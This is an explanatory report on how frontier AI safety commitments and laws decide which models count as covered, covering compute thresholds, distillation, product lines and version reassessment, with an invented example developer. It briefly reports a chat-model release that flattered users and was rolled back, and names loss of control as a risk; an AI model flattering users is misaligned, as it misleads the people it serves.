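# Which AI models frontier safety commitments cover when a developer has several product lines

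## Models, versions and product lines

Frontier AI safety commitments are promises and legal duties that require developers of the most capable AI models to test them for severe risks, add safeguards, and report on the tests and safeguards. The main risks are that a model helps with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, escapes human control, or speeds up AI research. Companies made some of these commitments voluntarily, at an international summit in 2024 and in their own documents. Laws in the European Union, California and New York impose the others.

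Nearly all frontier safety commitments apply to "a model", but the term can be ambiguous. A large developer may sell a chat model, a reasoning model, a coding agent and a small cheap model, while its staff use a stronger model that is not for sale. Several of these may come out of a single training run. Rules differ in how they count models, so they also differ in which of these the developer must test, protect or write up.

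### How one model becomes several

Development starts with a *base model*. The developer trains a neural network on an enormous quantity of text and other data, adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next. This run has traditionally taken most of the *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers write this number using powers of ten, so 8×10^25 is an 8 followed by 25 zeros.

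A base model does little more than continue text. Developers turn it into a product through *post-training*. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards successful attempts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, try different strategies and catch their own mistakes. (A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a release.) One base model can therefore yield a chat model after light post-training and a reasoning model after much heavier post-training. Further post-training on programming tasks can then turn the reasoning model into a coding agent.

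Each round produces a new *version*, and the developer also saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model made during training. Several versions can share one product name. In spring 2025 OpenAI released a new version of its chat model GPT-4o, found that it flattered users, and rolled it back. Customers saw the name "GPT-4o" throughout. OpenAI also warns that the scores it gives for older models may differ from those it published when those models launched, because it tested their latest versions.

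Developers often make small models by *distillation*, which means training a small model to imitate many answers generated by a large one. The small model gains part of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute, so its own training compute is a poor guide to what it can do.

A developer can also change a product without changing the model's weights. A model together with its tools, surrounding software and running-time settings is a *system*, and two systems can share one model. The top setting of GPT-5 in ChatGPT, gpt-5-thinking-pro, runs the model gpt-5-thinking with more parallel computation on each question. OpenAI judged the safety results for gpt-5-thinking to be "strong proxies" and did not run the tests again. A year later, it introduced "dots", always-on agents that each have a cloud computer and a browser and can work on a task for a long time. According to OpenAI's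 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dots run on the GPT-6 Astra model that the company already sold, but OpenAI ran additional tests on the risks of long and unprompted work.

### The lines that developers sell

A *product line* is a series of releases for one kind of use. In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI had two prominent lines, which customers chose between from a menu. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, answered quickly and served most ChatGPT users. The o-series, which began with o1 in September 2024 and was followed by o3 and o4-mini, reasoned at length before answering.

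In August 2025 the company put both under the name GPT-5. What carried that name was a fast model, a reasoning model and a router, a piece of software that passes each question to one or the other according to its difficulty, the tools it needs and the user's wording. Smaller "mini" models took over when a user hit the usage limit. OpenAI set out the line of descent in a table:

| Earlier model | GPT-5 model |
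|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano |
| o3 Pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro |

Every row continues an older line, so the merger mostly changed the names and interface. OpenAI's safety work also followed the rows, comparing gpt-5-thinking with o3 and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. At launch, OpenAI announced a precautionary "High" rating for biological and chemical risk and named gpt-5-thinking as the model it applied to. Asking whether "GPT-5" had that rating was ambiguous because the name covered six listed models, one of which was another of the six at a different setting.

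By late 2026 OpenAI was dividing its range mainly by price and difficulty of work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the "hardest projects" and Sol as the one for "everyday work". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists two models below them, which are GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast model for images, computer use and writing, and GPT-6 Luna, a model for simple tasks in bulk. The old split between chat and reasoning models is now mostly a setting that lets developers choose how much effort goes into reasoning, and on Terra and Luna they can switch reasoning off. On one discounted tariff in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6 Astra costs a hundred times as much per unit of text as GPT-6 Luna.

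The same OpenAI price list includes specialised cyber and life-sciences models, both for approved customers. It also lists "gpt-6.2-astra-law" under "legal model configurations", at the same price as ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra. A safety rule has to specify whether a configuration counts as a model, a version or a system. Another entry, "chat-latest", has a name that doesn't identify a specific version.

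OpenAI's current range includes models numbered 6, 6.1 and 6.2, and the newest is not the most capable. When OpenAI published its report on Terra on 26 October 2026, its most capable model on general sale was still the Astra model from early September.

OpenAI has been just as inconsistent in how it groups models in its reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, covers a "family of three models" with identical risk ratings. In September, OpenAI published a separate card for GPT-6 Astra, then covered Sol and Luna in an appendix nineteen days later. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers Terra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers Astra and Sol together.

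Models from one family can differ widely in ability. OpenAI's safety framework rates dangerous abilities "High" or, above that, "Critical". In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna High. On one of its tests, which asks for working attacks on recently disclosed software flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, Sol at most 5.5%, and Luna never. But the gap between product lines can close within months. In November, about two months later, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cyberattacks, including the one from the cheaper line, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. Only Astra reached High for another risk, the ability to speed up AI research.

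OpenAI's competitors sell in a similar way. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* found that all three companies restrict their strongest cyber products to vetted users: OpenAI through Daybreak, Anthropic through Glasswing, and Google through controlled access to Flash Cyber.

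*Sibling models* are models that one developer offers at the same time and that share a base model, training methods or safeguards. A shared brand is only weak evidence that two models share a base model, because developers can name their models however they like.

### The commitments and their four duties

The widest voluntary commitment dates from 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed up at the AI Seoul Summit, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the policy archive AGORA, commits the companies to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They must also set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they will stay below them and, in the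 extreme, abandon a model they cannot make safe enough. Each company also agreed to publish a *safety framework*, a document on how it tests for severe risks and what safeguards it then applies. The commitments cover only "frontier" models and systems, meaning highly capable general-purpose ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The UK government's definition for its 2023 summit was almost the same but referred to "today's most advanced models", whereas the Seoul definition doesn't specify a date.

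By December 2025 four more companies had signed and twelve had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR. Legislators have since built on these frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the resulting laws. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they breach it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, puts comparable duties on large developers. These laws give legal weight to company documents,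 which is a little awkward because many of them are vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, and the median score was 18%. They add that it is legally unclear what would count as a breach under SB 53.

These texts contain four duties, and a model can fall under one and outside another.

*Testing* means finding out whether a model has dangerous abilities. Most frameworks define *capability thresholds* for these tests, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. *Safeguards* are measures such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users and protecting its weights from theft. *Publication* covers both the framework and the reports on particular models. *Incident reporting* means telling a government when something has gone badly wrong.

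Safety commitments can cover a model fully for safeguards but only partly for testing, as happened with GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI did not run its tests for Critical biological ability on Luna, reasoning that Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all of the tests for the High level. It still gave Luna the High safeguards and published the results it had. The duties can also apply at different times. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards on GPT-6 Astra's use inside the company when there was no public release to report on.

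Most safety duties fall due around a model's development or release, but the duty to report an incident arises from the incident itself, which may involve a model whose tests ended long ago. This duty comes from the statutes. The Seoul signatories undertook to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but did not promise to report incidents to governments. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models. The term *covered model* is therefore unclear unless it is tied to a specific duty, such as testing or incident reporting.

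### An imaginary developer

Developers seldom disclose how much compute went into each of their models or which models were built from which, so it is hard to apply the rules to a real company. The example below therefore uses an imaginary company, and all its figures are invented.

The company trains base model B with 8×10^25 operations. It turns B into chat model C with a little post-training, and into reasoning model R with a great deal of reinforcement learning. A further round of reinforcement learning on programming turns R into coding agent A. Small model S has its own weights and is trained on data that R generated. Internal model I is built on a new, larger base model, and only the company's staff use it.

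| Model | Origin | Training compute (×10^25) | General | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, chat | B + 0.2 | 8.2 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| R, reasoning | B + 3 | 11 | 82 | 72 | 55 | 45 |
| A, coding agent | R + 0.5 | 11.5 | 76 | 58 | 74 | 65 |
| S, small | own training; R's data cost another 0.2 | 0.9, or 1.1 with the data | 62 | 50 | 28 | 18 |
| I, internal | new base | 30 | 93 | 86 | 88 | 82 |

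Higher scores mean greater ability. The company's framework has a capability threshold for cyber at 70, which A and I exceed.

In the table, model A used under 5% more compute than R but scores 19 points higher in cyber, enough to put it over the threshold, although its general and biology scores are lower. Model S used about a ninth of C's compute and scores only two points lower in cyber. A customer who asks for the company's best model gets R, which is below the cyber threshold, rather than A, which is above it.

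The Seoul definition gives several answers even when applied only to this company. If "the most advanced models" means those on sale, judged by general ability, only R qualifies. If any one dangerous ability is enough, A also qualifies, since it leads R in both cyber and autonomy. But if the comparison includes models in internal use, none of the four products matches I, which leads on every test. The definition also covers other developers' models, so a competitor's release could mean that R no longer counts as a frontier model, even if R hasn't changed. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York started from training compute, which doesn't change when a competitor releases a model.

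## Training compute thresholds in law

Three laws attach duties to a model once its training compute passes a threshold. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set it at 10^26. The imaginary company's reasoning model R exceeds both thresholds. Its chat model C exceeds only the EU threshold, although both models come from base model B.

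The thresholds also differ in legal force. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to be among the most advanced, but its developer can argue that it isn't. In California and New York, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model.

### The European presumption

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act has no simple test for this, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, however much compute its training used. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the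 Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

The EU AI Act gives developers some documentation and copyright duties for every general-purpose model. They must also test for severe risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model, but only if the model has "systemic risk". A model has systemic risk if the Commission designates it or if it has "high-impact capabilities", which "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition is close to the Seoul definition and just as hard to apply, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its total training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

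A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large first training run. The imaginary company plans to use 8×10^25 operations to train B, so it must notify the Commission before B exists if it intends to sell the results in Europe.

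With the notification, the developer may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results or forecasts. The European Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the argument would be difficult for C, which used more than eight times that amount. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the date of notification and expects that standard to rise, so a new model with C's abilities would have a better chance of exemption in 2028 than in 2026. If C refuses dangerous requests, that counts as managing its risk and isn't grounds for an exemption. The full duties apply while the Commission decides.

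### The American definitions

*California SB 53* (September 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The definition of a frontier model doesn't mention dangerous abilities or other companies' models.

New York began with a different definition. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as smaller models distilled from them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul objected that the act put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity",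 and signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments to New York's AI safety law on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original article with a new one. The new definition of a frontier model copies California's almost word for word and drops both the cost test and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final definition leaves out distilled models. A distilled model can still qualify if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, but small models rarely use anything like that much. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

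### What counts towards the total

A model's training compute depends on which work the developer includes. California and New York count the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The European Commission gives a general rule, with examples, that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California and New York |
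|---|---|---|
| First training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Need not count | Not mentioned |
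| Safety tests of the model | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the EU count includes the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. Compute used in a data-generation experiment that fails altogether doesn't count, since nothing from the experiment reaches the model.

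The EU annex doesn't name reinforcement learning, but the general rule clearly covers it. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into the model's attempts at tasks, including failed ones. Failed attempts resemble discarded samples, so their compute presumably counts too. But the guidelines let developers leave out the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade the attempts.

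Developers can estimate the total in two ways. For many language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of training tokens (the word fragments it is trained on). If B had 400 billion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, the total would be 6 × (4×10^11) × (3.3×10^13), or about 8×10^25 operations. Developers can also multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. If each chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that rate, training B would take 50,000 chips about 37 days.

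The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute if the developer believes the result is accurate within 30%. That margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but it is wide enough to determine whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it.

### The sums for the imaginary developer

| Model | Total compute | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California, New York) |
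|---|---|---|---|
| C, chat | 8.2×10^25 | Yes | No |
| R, reasoning | 1.1×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| A, coding agent | 1.15×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| S, small | 9×10^24, or 1.1×10^25 with R's data | Only with the data | No |
| I, internal | 3×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

B used 8×10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold. The light post-training for C added 2×10^24, leaving C below the threshold, but the reinforcement learning for R added 3×10^25 and put R above it. California counts later training as well as the first training run. If it didn't, neither R nor A would be a frontier model. This rule matters a great deal for companies that build several products on one base.

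In the EU, small model S is the difficult case. Its own training used 9×10^24 operations, just under the line. R's work in generating the training data used another 2×10^24, and because the company kept the data private, the total comes to 1.1×10^25. Small changes reverse the result:

- If the company published the data, it could leave that compute out, and S would fall below the line with exactly the same abilities.
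- If the company used one sample in ten and the EU counted only those, the total would be 9.2×10^24, also below the line.
- If the company honestly estimated the total at 9×10^24, the true figure of 1.1×10^25 would be within the 30% margin.

The European Commission also defines a model in an unusual way, treating everything a developer builds from one large first training run as a single model throughout its life. On that reading, C, R and A are one model in the EU, while the American definition puts C on the other side of the threshold from R and A. S is less clear. It has its own weights and training, which suggests a separate model, but the Commission names distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart.

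Under the single-model approach, the annex has no rule on whether to add together the compute used for separate products built on the same base model. Suppose another base model used 8×10^24 operations and the company made two products from it, each with a further 1.5×10^24. Each product took 9.5×10^24 operations in total, including the base model, which is below the threshold. But the total for the "model" is 1.1×10^25, which is above it.

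### When another company modifies the model

The EU guidelines apply a different rule when another company modifies a model. The European Commission regards that company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, which as a rule of thumb means that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifying company must notify the Commission and meet the testing and safeguard requirements. The Commission expects few modifications to reach this threshold at present. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to avoid burdening companies that build on existing models.

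Suppose an outside company licensed B and did R's reinforcement learning itself. It would use 3×10^25 operations, or 37.5% of the 8×10^25 used to train B, and would become the provider of a new model. When the original developer does the same work, the result still counts as the old model. If the outside company instead licensed R and turned it into coding agent A, it would add only 5×10^24 operations, under 5% of R's total, and would not become a provider, even though this step takes the model past the original developer's own cyber threshold.

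Outsiders often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3×10^24. The company that turned R into A would exceed that threshold and become a provider after all, so its legal position would depend on whether R's developer had disclosed the training compute.

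California's law has a different gap because it defines a "frontier developer" as someone who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test. If the company that made B used 8×10^25 operations and another company added 3×10^25, the resulting model is above the threshold, but neither company used 10^26 operations itself. Read literally, the definition may leave this model without a frontier developer. Cooley nevertheless advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's nearly identical law covers them.

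### Tests on the company

California uses a second threshold, based on company revenue, to determine how extensive a developer's obligations are. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York adopted the same figure when it amended the RAISE Act.

If the imaginary company earned $600 million last year, California requires it to publish a safety framework that applies to R, A and I. When it releases R or A, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. It has further duties on internal use, which are relevant to I. If it earned $400 million, it wouldn't have to publish the framework or the risk summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report on each release, with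 basic facts such as the date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

C doesn't meet the compute threshold, so these rules don't cover it, whatever the developer's revenue. If a critical safety incident involves R, the company must report it within 15 days in California and, once the RAISE Act is in force, within 72 hours in New York. If the same incident involves C, the California Legislature only encourages a report.

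Revenue is also an odd measure of a developer's capacity to create risk. A new laboratory may spend heavily on training before it earns much, and it would avoid the larger set of duties unless an affiliate's revenue put it over the threshold. The original RAISE Act instead covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in all, which would have included such a laboratory. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written before the RAISE Act was amended, noted that the two tests could cover different companies.

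The EU has no revenue floor for systemic-risk duties, although its Code of Practice allows smaller firms to comply in simpler ways. New York, unlike California, exempts accredited colleges that do academic research.

### How well compute works as a measure

Developers can know a model's training compute before the model exists, unlike its results on ability tests, so they can plan safety work and notify regulators in time. Compute also reflects both the model's size and the amount of training data in one figure. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but the most suitable basis available for now. However, outsiders can seldom check a developer's figure.

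Compute thresholds fail most clearly for distilled models, as the small gap in ability between S and C shows. S gains R's abilities through the training data, but the EU total includes only the part of R's compute used to generate that data. If the total also included the compute used to train R, S would come to about 1.2×10^26 and exceed every threshold. But that rule would cover too many models. A toy model trained on a few thousand of R's answers would be assigned all of R's training compute and count as a frontier model.

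The totals also leave out compute used when the model runs, such as the extra computation behind OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-pro. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice on severe risks, requires developers to consider this compute when they assess a model. In the EU, it can therefore affect how thoroughly a developer examines a covered model, but it doesn't count toward the 10^25 threshold.

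A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as training runs grow. In July 2025, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4, which was already more than two years old, among the models above 10^25. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more would probably cross that threshold within months. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower European threshold of 10^23 by mid-2025 and thought another 126 might exceed it. Fewer models exceed California's threshold, but an exact count would require figures that developers mostly don't publish.

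The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter consider this a serious problem. In a statement published with the chapter, they say they wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urge the European Commission to raise the threshold, give developers a fast way to contest the presumption, consider measures other than compute, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

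Their two figures measure different things, though. Fifteen providers with ten products each would account for 150 models, even if no new company had crossed the line. The imaginary company has four products or internal models above 10^25 FLOP, not counting S, and the Commission's single-model approach treats three of them as one model. The number of providers above the line better indicates whether the Code is reaching companies it wasn't written for.

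There is also a case for leaving the threshold where it is, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a competitor releases a better one. If the threshold rose with the frontier, developers would no longer have duties for such models. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, but left them for later legislation. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the chairs have the better argument about the purpose of the current law. A definition based on absolute danger would better support keeping older models covered.

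The Commission has been slow to decide on the compute threshold. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. The EU amended the AI Act in July through the Digital Omnibus, but none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concerns the 10^25 threshold. Mayer Brown also gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but it describes the same 10^23 criterion, and the Commission's own page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025.

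### Alternatives to a fixed number

The European Commission can already designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the kinds of input and output, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. S could therefore come under the full duties even at 9×10^24 operations. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. The developer must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons for the request.

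Designation suits a distilled model with surprising abilities, but someone has to notice the model first, and the developer has no systemic-risk duties until the Commission decides. Designation therefore works best as a correction to a general rule. The Commission can also change the rule itself by moving the compute threshold or adding benchmarks, and according to its FAQ, it must adjust the threshold when technology requires it.

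By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Legislature told it to favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. It must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere and follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

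The department can't change the definitions itself. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general rewrite them by regulation, but the final version requires the Legislature to adopt any update. An urgent correction would therefore need a new law. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) expects the definitions to expand over time, but they could easily narrow instead. The department's review is supposed to keep "frontier model" at the frontier of development, which would favor raising the compute threshold as training runs grow, and a higher threshold would cover fewer models.

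Legislators can also name dangerous abilities directly. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one of the "precursor" traits it lists. The magazine Reason objected in November 2026, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the proposal would cover existing systems.

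A definition based on traits could cover a small distilled model and leave out a huge but harmless one. It has to be worded more exactly than a compute threshold, especially in a ban, where a mistake makes a product illegal instead of adding a report. It also gives developers less warning. The hypothetical company could calculate A's compute in advance, but it would have to test the model to find the jump in its cyber score.

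## When a new version needs a new assessment

Developers usually keep training a model after they have assessed it. Before releasing each new version, they have to decide whether the old assessment still holds, a short check is enough, or the full set of tests must be run again. A compute threshold doesn't help with this decision, because a model above the threshold stays above it after more training. Rules on new versions instead require a comparison with an earlier version, which they mostly leave to the developer.

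### Google's definition of a model

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) treats two versions as one model if their "base capabilities stem primarily from" a single large first training run. A chat model and a reasoning model built on the same base model therefore count as one model, even if Google sells them under different names. Google still promises additional testing on new versions.

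The word "primarily" was easy to apply when the first training run took nearly all the compute. It is harder to apply when a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning afterwards, and Google gives no figure at which later training would outweigh the first run. The phrase "base capabilities" seems to refer to what the base model could already do. If so, even very heavy post-training would not make it a different model.

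The framework covers only "frontier" models. These are general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, whose "agentic and reasoning-based general capabilities near or exceed those of other Google models". The Seoul definition compares a model with the whole industry, but Google compares it only with its own range. Google therefore doesn't need to know about its competitors' models, and a release by OpenAI can't remove a Google model from the framework. A much stronger Google flagship might, because a small, cheap model may then no longer be near the company's frontier, even if it could beat the flagship of two years earlier. Google "may" run a lighter check on models off the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

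### Google's procedure

Google's process has three steps.

1. Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, Google carries out a full "critical capability assessment". It makes an exception for some small, low-risk releases. Testers use evaluations built around particular threats, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and try to give the model the tools and running-time compute that real users would have. They then judge how close the model is to Google's capability thresholds.
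2. After later post-training runs, Google carries out a lighter "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints. This draws on the model's provenance, size, modality (the kinds of input and output it handles) and scores on general benchmarks. Google "may" also run short versions of the threat-based tests.
3. Google repeats the full assessment only if the new version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that this gain could materially undermine its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Google calls such a change a "substantial modification".

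The lighter check compares a version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, which may be several releases old. This is a good rule because if Google compared each version only with the one before it, several small improvements could add up to a large one without any of them looking material.

Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan, because the next version may cross the main threshold before the next full assessment. This margin gives warning when capabilities improve gradually, but a version that improves a lot in one round of training can cross both thresholds at once.

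The test for a substantial modification also depends entirely on capability. If a round of post-training makes a model more likely to answer dangerous questions but no more capable, the risk rises, but the test doesn't require a full assessment. Google may still catch the problem through monitoring after release, which can lead it to revise its assessment of the remaining risk, but by then the version is already in use.

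### "Substantially modified" in California

California's SB 53 makes a similar distinction for publication. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The developer can put the required information in a system card. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide that a change to a model is substantial enough to need a report.

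The Legislature therefore let each company set the criterion that determines how often it must report. There is a practical case for this, since a definition written in 2025 might not have suited the training methods of 2026. But large developers must also comply with their own frameworks, and a vague criterion is easier to comply with. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to tell anyone how they decide.

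Google's two-part test is the clearest answer among the large developers' frameworks, and its term "substantial modification" nearly matches the one in SB 53. But the test only determines when Google repeats its assessment, so applying it to SB 53 means assuming that Google also publishes a report at that point.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, contains no test for "substantially modified". Under its closest rule, OpenAI will update a model's risk report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the model's risks. Its examples are a material change in capabilities through further post-training, a riskier use or integration of the model, and a serious incident. This rule is broader than Google's test because it covers cases where risk rises without any gain in capability.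 However, OpenAI limits this commitment to models subject to the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its "most capable frontier models". It won't consider an update necessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's comparison rules. Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, such as when it releases an updated model.

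OpenAI has reported more often than this text requires. It published an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra in October and a new card for the GPT-6.2 models in November. But OpenAI could drop this practice more easily than a written commitment, and SB 53 requires a written criterion. A regulator might accept OpenAI's update rule as that criterion, but on a plain reading of the statute, the rule addresses a different issue and, as written, covers only some of the company's models.

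xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, has the same gap. The company promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It "may also conduct smaller-scale model evaluations" at trigger points, one of which is "the release of an updated model", and this wording is almost identical to OpenAI's. xAI also makes evaluations a precondition for public release, but it doesn't specify how extensive they must be for an update. The previous edition, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), declared that it complied with SB 53. Among the things xAI "may publish", it listed benchmark results for "new major releases", but it gave no test for deciding which releases were major.

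Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary standard. Its response to the California requirement on modified models therefore belongs in the compliance framework, but outsiders can't follow how that document has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how twelve developers revise their frameworks, found that Anthropic issued four versions between December 2025 and July 2026 and withdrew the first three. The remaining changelog lists new risk tiers, thresholds and terminology, but has no entry on modified models.

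Anthropic's voluntary policy used to have a much more definite rule. It called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computation, had grown at least fourfold. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. Anthropic measured these improvements by time because it had no better metric for their effect. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the rule with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule but, Zhu found, didn't mention dropping the fourfold trigger.

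The South Korean company Naver also dropped a numerical rule. It had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Numbers like these are crude, but an outsider can check much more easily whether a developer has reached them than whether it "believes" that a gain could undermine its safety argument.

In March 2025, Meta replaced the text of version 1.1 of its framework without changing the version number. According to Zhu, the original scope statement included models that match the capabilities of the most advanced ones, while the new text covered only models that exceed them. The new text would not have covered an update that only matched the most advanced models. Meta has since published version 2, in which Zhu counts 81 material changes.

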